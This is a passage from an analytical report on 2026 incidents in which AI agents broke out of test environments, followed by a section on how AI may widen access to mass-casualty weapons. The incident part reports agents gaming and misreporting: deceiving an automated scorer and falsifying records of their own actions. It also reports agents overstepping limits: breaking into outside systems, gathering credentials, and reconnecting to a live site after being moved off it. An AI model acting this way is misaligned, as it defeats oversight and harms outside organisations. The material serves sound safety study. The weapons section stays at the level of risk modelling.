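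OpenAI and the outside investigators differ slightly on the motive for the attack. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Many agents fit more than one group. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully.

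Studying the judge in order to deceive it is closer to what Christiano expects of a system trained on scores than looking up answers, which is ordinary cheating. The agents seem to have done both, and the notes are not always clear enough to tell the two apart.

During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI's agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed systems outside their task and sent each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI says that training reinforced the probing, and that this may have made the model more likely to do the same in the July tests. This is the most direct evidence in the case for the first link in the chain, in which training instils an unintended aim. The evidence is still correlational, because OpenAI has not shown that penalising the probing during training would have prevented the break-in.

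The habit also appeared outside hacking exercises. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get onto the internet through the internal server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a protein file left the first known note asking other agents for help.

The incident gives mixed support to the argument that many different goals lead a system to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The agents gathered access and credentials, often with no clear idea of how these would help. But many did not protect their own runs. Several risked or gave up their chance of passing to test something for the others, and one agreed to an experiment after another agent warned it of "permadeath". The first agent on the main board passed its research to a newer one with a larger computing budget.

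This behaviour makes sense if the agents were pursuing a goal that other agents could carry on. An agent with hundreds of helpers has less reason to stay on than Russell's coffee robot, which must keep running because nobody else will fetch the coffee. An operator who plans for a single system that resists shutdown might therefore prepare for the wrong problem. Ending one run would achieve little if another agent could still read its notes on a shared server.

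Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. One of these wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical". Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But over 90% of the 533 agents that were already on the board at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

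Agents also falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. The trials were small, and the stated purpose of the falsification was to deceive the automated scorer. It is still a problem for oversight, because people who investigate an incident depend on the same records.

The investigators reported several limits on their work. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information, although they say it made no undisclosed redactions important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material because the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable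 than the claims about motives or about how rarely agents tried to deceive people.

### Other incidents in 2026

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases from July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left their test environments and reached outside systems. Cross also reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one in twelve. The study is more informative than a list of incidents because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. However, the Institute was testing the agents' hacking skills, so we can infer little from the rate about an agent that books travel or writes reports.

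Some agents' mistakes reached government systems. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August. The direct damage may be only some wasted staff time. But the agents were using a live government service during what was supposed to be a test, and the case became public only in October. Jay Clayton, head of the White House task force, said the government had told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems.

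The most recent case began on 20 October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see how agents would behave when their task had no solution. It told them to obtain the official answers to made-up problems, supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and records of the test.

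Epoch noticed the activity and set up a decoy for the agents to attack and a hotline for writing to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests and used the hotline 487 times. They also tried more than 200 times to reach the test's records, and some posed as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

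If the identification is right, another developer's model behaved much as OpenAI's had when it faced an impossible task. That would make it harder to blame the July incident on one unusual research model. But the agents had been told never to give up, so the experiment cannot show how often they would go this far under normal instructions.

Outsiders usually learn too little about incidents involving AI agents to compare them properly. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 public reports of agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. OpenAI was unusually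 open about the Hugging Face incident, which is partly why that case dominates the discussion. Nobody knows how many incidents companies have missed or kept to themselves, so the 59 cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents take such actions.

US banks have reacted quickly. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), they are limiting how long their AI agents can work, keeping passwords from them and preparing to operate without the agents if they have to be shut down. No bank had been affected at the time of the report, and one source said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of cautious adoption, though the July failure began at an AI developer.

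### Controlled tests

Incidents show that a behavior is possible, and controlled tests can measure how often it occurs under fixed conditions. But test results are easy to misread. In a hypothetical test, a newer model completes an attack nobody asked for in 28% of simulated runs, compared with 7% for an older model.

The newer model would then complete such attacks four times as often, but it need not be four times as likely to try to exceed its instructions. A more skilled model would complete more attacks even if both models tried equally often. Such a result would therefore combine two links in the chain, unintended aims and capability. OpenAI also ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, so the results better reflect what a model does without those safeguards than what a customer would encounter.

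OpenAI's follow-up suggests that safeguards make a large difference. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and nobody outside the company appears to have reproduced it. Even if it holds, it is reassuring mainly about public products, because developers often need to study a model without its safeguards. The July agents did their damage in a test of that kind.

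All these tests could mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The July agents knew they were taking one. OpenAI calls their reasoning about the scorer "metagaming", meaning that a model thinks about how its developers will mark it as well as about the task. In October, Trajectory Labs moved its experiment to a local copy of Epoch's website, but some agents noticed the switch, found the real site and reconnected to it. When the researchers blocked the direct connection, agents looked for another route to the site.

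In both cases, the agents recognised a test and used that knowledge to look compliant or to get out, rather than behaving well. The usual worry is instead that a model will behave perfectly until the stakes are real. We can learn almost nothing from these cases about how common that is, since a model that behaved well because it had spotted a test would leave no incident to investigate. We therefore still lack the evidence of consistent behaviour that would most support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

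### A takeover in miniature, or learned cheating

In the summary he and Wiblin published with his lectures, Christiano says he thinks the Hugging Face case unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. Agents with a shared aim found each other without permission, pooled their resources, broke into an outside company and then took control of the computers that ran their own tests. But they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for a full takeover. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the case a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

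Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, interpret the same events differently. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The agents used tactics that training had rewarded, many of which human hackers have used for decades. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, with standard safeguards turned off. The writers compare such episodes to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails. They think fear of a hostile machine distracts from the more obvious danger that people will misuse these tools.

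Much of this is right, and OpenAI's hundredfold result supports it. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the attack also told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. But the essay goes too far when it says that every prominent incident took place in a setting designed to test a model's limits. The first attempts to reach the internet came during a training task about a spreadsheet. The essay also finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in publicly released models under reasonable safeguards. The condition about safeguards matters, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when it took part in the attack with some of its safeguards off.

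The writers also call misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to models that follow bad instructions and to models that ignore good ones, and because humans disagree about what they want. This may be a fair complaint about some of the larger debates, but in the July tests the instructions named the only flaw that each agent was allowed to use, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. We don't need a theory of human values to see that the agents pursued something else.

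The dispute over volition matters less than it seems, because Christiano's argument does not require an agent to have a will of its own. He thinks that training rewards cheating and that models carry the habit into new settings, which is very close to the essay's explanation. The main disagreement is about how far the habit would go. Better training and stronger sandboxes should contain the problem if the agents had learned only a limited set of tricks for passing tests. But if they had learned to remove whatever stands between them and a high score, they could eventually treat people who try to stop them as obstacles to remove.

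The evidence from July is mixed. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some took it for a technical fault and decided to wait. The investigators found that agents often planned how to evade automated security checks but seldom wrote about deceiving people. But agents also gave harmful files innocent descriptions that could have misled Hugging Face's staff, and one considered keeping a method from the other agents so that nobody would close the gap it had found. These examples are few, and none shows what the agents would have done if a person had openly tried to end their runs.

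According to The Decoder, METR has said that an inquiry into such an incident should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. The July investigation covered neither question. The most useful experiment would test both questions on similar agents. Researchers would give the agents hard tasks, a clear way to report that a task is impossible, and a simulated supervisor who tries to stop them before they finish. They would then repeat the experiment with models whose training had not rewarded cheating.

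If the agents stopped when told to, and the attacks disappeared once they had an honest way out, the Breakthrough Journal's reading would look much stronger. If they had an honest way out but still hid their work from the supervisor or tried to disable the means of stopping them, that would support Christiano's view, particularly if the behaviour increased with the model's abilities. The agents would have to believe the supervisor was real, which the Epoch case suggests will be hard to arrange.

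## How AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people

An AI system that does what its user asks could still contribute to a catastrophe if the user wants to kill people. How far AI widens access to weapons of mass destruction depends on which parts of the work it makes easier, because an attacker has to complete every part.

### The stages of an attack

In simple terms, an attacker forms the intent to kill on a large scale, plans the attack, obtains materials, produces a weapon and delivers it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into similar stages and classifies each by the kind of barrier an attacker faces. The table uses this classification for every stage after intent.

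| Stage | Main barrier | Where AI could help | What AI cannot easily supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Few people want mass killing | Success may look more likely, which could draw in more people | A motive |
| Planning | Information | Finding and explaining published science | Very little |
| Materials | Physical access and suppliers' checks | General advice | The materials themselves |
| Production | Tacit knowledge | Explaining techniques and diagnosing mistakes | Practised hands and working equipment |
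| Delivery | Physical and operational difficulty | Some help with planning | People and equipment in the right place |

Tacit knowledge matters most in production. Written instructions often leave out details that their author took for granted, and when an experiment fails, an experienced colleague knows which of several possible causes to check first. A chatbot might do part of that colleague's job, but it cannot give the user manual skill. It also has to rely on the user's reports, so a novice who misdescribes a problem may get useless advice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also says that technical execution during production is often the main barrier.

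People have underestimated this barrier before. A 2003 article described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off". In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed as a myth the idea that the growth of amateur biology would give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need.

The barrier may not last, however. Anterola and colleagues cite systems that automate the design of experiments, and others that use AI with smart glasses and robots to guide laboratory work in real time. They also cite RAND researchers Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who dispute that a lack of tacit knowledge still stops people from doing advanced virology. None of this work demonstrates a complete weapon. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the physical and tacit barriers still hold but are eroding, so planners should keep checking them.

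### What the multiplication implies

Suppose that *N* people make a serious attempt each year. The expected number of successful attacks is

Expected attacks = *N* × *P*(planning) × *P*(materials) × *P*(production) × *P*(delivery)

Each *P* is the chance of getting through that stage. Intent has no *P* because *N* counts only people who try. With invented chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the product is 0.005, so one attempt in 200 would succeed. If 20 people tried each year, we would expect about one successful attack a decade.

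| Change to the example | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Planning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| Planning becomes certain | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Materials rise from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Attempts rise from 20 to 40 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Materials and production both double | 0.020 | 0.40 |

Doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the overall chance, but an easy stage leaves little room for improvement. In this example, perfect help with planning could only double the number of attacks, while perfect help with materials would raise it tenfold. A chatbot's excellent knowledge of textbook biology is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself. Defences at one stage can also offset AI's help at another. If AI doubled the chance of success in production, suppliers could cancel the effect with better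 checks that halved the chance of obtaining materials.

Doubling the number of attempts has the same effect as doubling the chance of success at one stage. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how much the number of capable people can matter. It estimates the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. In one scenario, AI helps attackers plan and enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to produce a dangerous virus. The number of people who can produce one rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody adds new safeguards.

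Specialists account for very little of that increase. Righetti assumes that AI would raise the share of people who could produce such a virus from 20% to 40% among the about 150,000 doctoral laboratory biologists, and from 1% to 11% among the about 20 million people with the bachelor's degrees.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to check a model of this kind against real events, and agreement among reviewers can't replace that check. I trust these models more to show which assumptions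 matter than to estimate the level of risk.

### When the stages are not independent

Groups that succeed at one stage are more likely to succeed at the next, because skill carries over. Multiplying the average success rates for each stage ignores this. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of two stages, while the others have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true success rate is 0.41 because the skilled groups usually pass both. Anterola and colleagues avoid this error by making separate estimates for each type of attacker, and by estimating the chance of passing each stage for those who have already passed the earlier ones.

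Attackers may also have more than one way through a stage. If two independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

A model that counted only one route would understate the chance by nearly half.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that making and delivering a weapon on an industrial scale is easier to monitor and detect. A group that produces more of a weapon may therefore be less likely to deliver it.

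AI creates further links because one system can help at several stages. If it raised the chance of success by half at each of the four stages, the total would rise about fivefold, although no single improvement would look alarming. It could also increase *N*, since people who once thought an attack hopeless might now try. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges with moderate confidence that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. It calls more severe attacks a realistic possibility.

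### Novices, experts and their tools

AI could give novices basic competence, or it could help trained groups and states make more harmful weapons than they already can. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar distinction that OpenAI draws between increasing access to known biological threats and helping to create new ones.

AI that helps novices mainly raises the number of capable attackers and their chance of success. When it helps experts, it may add few attacks but make each one far deadlier, so counting attacks alone would miss most of the effect. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the expected number of attacks by the harm each would do. In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year when AI helps with laboratory skills and planning, and to 50,000 if it also helps attackers find more dangerous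 viruses.

Some AI companies set a separate safety threshold for each kind of help. Anthropic's lower threshold covers help to people with basic technical training, and its upper one covers help to groups, such as expert teams, that could cause damage far beyond past catastrophes. The wording is hard to apply, and according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold.

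Whether a few powerful attackers or many weak ones are more dangerous depends partly on how many difficult steps an attack involves. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled both groups in *Who Should We Fear More* and found that a biological attack would probably come from a powerful attacker, but that weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

The number of steps in an attack can determine whether powerful or weak attackers account for most successes. Suppose a powerful attacker has a 0.9 chance of success at each step and a weak one 0.3, and there are 500 weak attackers for every powerful one. Over seven steps, the powerful attacker is 3⁷ = 2,187 times as likely to succeed, so most successful attacks would come from powerful attackers despite their smaller numbers. Over four steps the advantage is only 3⁴ = 81, so most would come from weak ones.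 The result also depends on whether the steps are equally hard. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson themselves accepted that one much harder step might overturn a conclusion about which attackers matter most.

Many risk assessments concentrate on lone attackers. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a warning from Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that this focus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". I think they have a point, because a trained group may already have a laboratory and money and lack only one piece of expertise, so a little help could make a large difference. Righetti focused on lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to change the outcome. He regards his figures as closer to a lower bound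 for the total biological risk.

The two kinds of help also tend to come from different tools. A general chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, so it mainly makes information easier to get for people who know little. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on data such as protein sequences, that can propose new biological designs. People usually need training to give these tools a sensible problem, judge the answer and make the result in a laboratory.

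*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that one such tool, a protein model called ESM3, could make four of the seven steps in a standard attack chain easier. These are subjective judgements about what is plausible, and making a step easier falls far short of removing it.

The distinction between chatbots and biological design tools may become less useful if chatbots become able to run the design tools for people who could not use them alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds clearer risks from language models combined with biological tools than from language models alone, whose contribution researchers still dispute. Testing either tool alone could therefore miss the combined effect.

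### Why biology dominates the debate

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post about the spread of weapons, distinguishes between weapons that are hard to make because they require expertise and those that require scarce materials. AI mainly threatens to make the first kind easier to produce. The post puts biological weapons in that group because it considers a basic laboratory affordable even for some non-state groups.

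Biological weapons can also spread on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster, so an attacker would not need to produce enough to reach every victim. Any gain in an attacker's expertise could therefore increase the harm by an unusually large amount.

Killing more people with chemical weapons generally takes more material and better delivery, because the chemicals do not multiply after release. Governments also monitor many of the ingredients. But *AI and Cheap Weapons* warns that AI could weaken those controls by helping to design weapons whose ingredients regulators do not track.

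The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard weapons of mass destruction can be to produce and deliver, even for a rich group. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on such weapons. Its biological attacks failed. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway injured more than 5,000 people and killed 13, far fewer than it might have killed.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* claims that better technical help would have made the cult's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". I think this is too confident. The cult's members did not always know what they had got wrong, so they might not have asked an AI system the right questions. Better advice also would not have solved every delivery problem.

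Nuclear weapons require fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Producing it takes large industrial plants, which AI advice cannot replace. If a group has a one in 100,000 chance of obtaining the material, perfect advice about everything else cannot raise its chance of building a bomb above one in 100,000.

AI might help a state run a nuclear programme more efficiently, but that is a different threat from a small group building a bomb. Fearon suggests that AGI might begin to widen access to nuclear weapons, or at least to radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin treats advanced nuclear arms as a long-term AI risk. He classes biological and cyber weapons as near-term risks because AI's contribution to them is largely software and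 they can do great damage at relatively low cost.

### How dangerous capabilities spread

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can no longer control the model, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how a company releases its model. They set the factor at 1 for a model the public can use through its developer's service and below 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, but the evidence for its exact size is weak.

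Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so a company's safeguards can restrict access to a new ability only until open models catch up. Suppose a closed model could first give serious help with a weapon in January, and open models caught up nine months later (an invented figure). Governments would have until October to improve suppliers' checks, disease surveillance and emergency plans before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

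A delay measured on programming or mathematics tests may be a poor guide to the delay for weapons. A developer might lengthen the delay for weapons by leaving dangerous biology out of an open model's training, or someone might shorten it by later training an open model on that material.

Theft could remove the delay, because a thief could take the newest model before its developer released it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about hackers and also about insiders, including employees who might leak weights for ideological reasons. A state that steals a model and keeps it secret adds one dangerous user. If the thief publishes the model, the effect is much like that of an open release, except that the developer may not have finished testing the model or removed its most dangerous abilities.

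Falling prices spread capability more slowly but are harder to stop. As methods become more efficient, an ability that once needed an expensive data centre may run on much cheaper hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to uranium, since governments can try to track both. The comparison is useful for the newest models, which need many chips, but less so for last year's abilities if they soon run on ordinary computers, because the amount of fissile material needed for a weapon stays about the same.

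AI is one of several technologies putting capabilities once limited to state programmes within reach of others. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also points to laboratory automation and the falling cost of reading and making DNA. Even strict controls on AI would leave these trends in place.

### Should governments deny access?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a test for when to share a dual-use technology. If it helps defenders more than attackers, people should share it widely. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, whether to share it is debatable. If it favours attackers and the harm could become catastrophic, governments should restrict it.

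They put biological weapons in the last group because a disease can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure. An attacker may also need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to be tested, produced and distributed to millions of people.

The main argument against restricting AI is that it would also slow defensive work. Researchers could use capable biological models to design vaccines and detect new diseases, and open weights let outsiders look for dangerous flaws in a model without a company's permission. Many of the capabilities that make a model valuable in medicine also make it dangerous, so a broad restriction could prevent a lot of useful research. Fearon himself hopes that AGI would be good at designing vaccines and antidotes.

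This argument seems stronger for cyber defence, where companies can quickly patch software that updates often. In biology, a better vaccine design helps only after someone has made and distributed the vaccine. If manufacturers could do that in weeks, the case for openness would be considerably stronger.

For now, I find the case for denying access persuasive for a narrow set of AI abilities that would seriously help someone with mass-casualty weapons, and much weaker for general-purpose models as a whole. Giving vetted researchers access to the restricted abilities would preserve some of the defensive benefit, but companies or governments would then decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, which could exclude smaller laboratories and poorer countries.

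Governments can also reduce the risk in ways that don't depend on the AI model. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and spending more on intelligence and disruption, as well as building better AI safeguards. Its writer thinks bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technical limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. If that is right, controls on materials, such as DNA screening, are especially valuable because they still work against someone who has downloaded an unrestricted model.

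### Fearon's comparison with nuclear deterrence

Fearon thinks the spread of these weapons would be a more serious effect of AGI than the end of nuclear deterrence, which he considers unlikely. He uses AGI loosely, for everything from present systems to superintelligence. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing. AGI could change this only by enabling a nearly perfect disarming strike or defence. No attacker could test either under real conditions, and the other side would keep looking for ways around it.

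Fearon judges that two of the problems on Mitre and Predd's list, wonder weapons and systemic shifts in power, are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or pre-emptive attacks. He would give more attention to nonexperts whom AI could help build weapons of mass destruction. States that consider using biological or chemical weapons have to worry about retaliation and about infecting their own people, and arms control restrains some of them. A lone attacker may not be deterred by any of this. If AGI let people everywhere make deadly, highly infectious pathogens, Fearon thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

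Righetti roughly estimates that, in his AI scenario, about 6 in every 100 million capable science and engineering graduates would try to make such a virus in a given year. If all 20 million graduates were capable, even that low rate would produce about one attempt a year from this group alone.

Fearon is only slightly more worried about individuals and small groups than about states, and he presents this ranking as a guess. The ranking is most convincing for weapons that spread by themselves, since other weapons are still hard to produce and deliver on a large scale. He thinks the danger gives the United States and China a common interest in limiting access, but he expects the peaceful uses of the same systems to make this extremely difficult.

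## What studies show about AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps them, so studies use substitutes, ranging from written tests to laboratory work with harmless materials. Developers also assess their own models and sometimes catch a user doing something suspicious. Realistic substitutes are hard to arrange, so there are many written tests but only one large laboratory trial. Nearly all of this work concerns biology, and the evidence on chemical weapons is much more limited.

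### Written tests

AI models now outscore specialists on written questions about laboratory problems. The best-known set, the Virology Capabilities Test, comes from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

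Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices this test and seven others, with and without access to AI models from mid-2025. Their results for people appear below, next to the scores that Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports for newer models.

| Who took the virology test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
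| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |
| Newer AI models alone | 55–61% |

The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. Only ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the written tests, and they alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer coding tasks.

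Across all eight tests, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. But 4.16 is the ratio of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). Accuracy itself rose by a factor closer to 3.5, which is still a large gain.

The AI group did no better on one long virology task, scoring 53% against 58% for the internet group. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so much of AI's usual advantage may come from finding the right source. This explanation is tentative because an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

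Models working alone often beat novices using the same models. A novice may ask a vague question or reject a correct answer. This gap could shrink as people get better at using AI, or as AI agents do more of the work.

### Planning exercises

Planning exercises come closer to a real attack than question-and-answer tests do, because the planner has to decide what to ask and how to combine the answers. Early exercises found that AI help had little effect. In January 2024, RAND reported that teams planning a fictional biological attack with a chatbot did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI reported a similar result that month from a study of 50 biologists and 50 students. Participants with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on tasks related to making a biological threat than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

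Those models are now several generations old. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times.

Specialists who test chatbots for AI companies have also described alarming conversations. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that one chatbot volunteered steps in a hypothetical attack that he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Collecting and explaining scattered public information can still make it more useful. But these conversations had no comparison group, and Relman is an expert, so we can learn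 little from them about what a novice could have found or used.

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the most recent exercise, a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, to find out how much risk releasing Beam would add.

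A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably ask how much it adds to the help already available, but the answer can mislead a government. If five successive models each helped 10% more than the last, no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise the level of help by about 61%.

### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence comes from a trial of novices doing the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects.

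The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

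Hong and colleagues gave the participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's devices. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them.

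| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended regularly. The result for regular attendees is weaker evidence because those in the AI group may differ from those in the other group in ways that random assignment would have balanced.

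The AI group also got further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This could matter if people had more than eight weeks, because someone who reaches a late step may eventually finish.

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

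### What the trial can and cannot rule out

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true multiple lies in that range if the model's assumptions are right. AI's effect could therefore range from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be without AI.

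The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference, although the estimated probability of some benefit from the statistical model is 85.5%. A doubling is also well within the interval. A fivefold or tenfold gain looks very unlikely for similar novices doing similar tasks with mid-2025 models, but the interval does not apply to trained biologists or later models.

For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A gain of 1.42 at each of three stages of an attack would raise the chance of success by a factor of about 2.9, but this calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that AI helps equally with each.

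The trial also left out parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. An attacker's job would be harder in those respects, but an attacker could work with others and spend years on it.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which has a stake in the result. The forum had one representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance, which would have made it hard to replace an unwelcome result with a more favorable one.

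### Clumsy hands or bad advice

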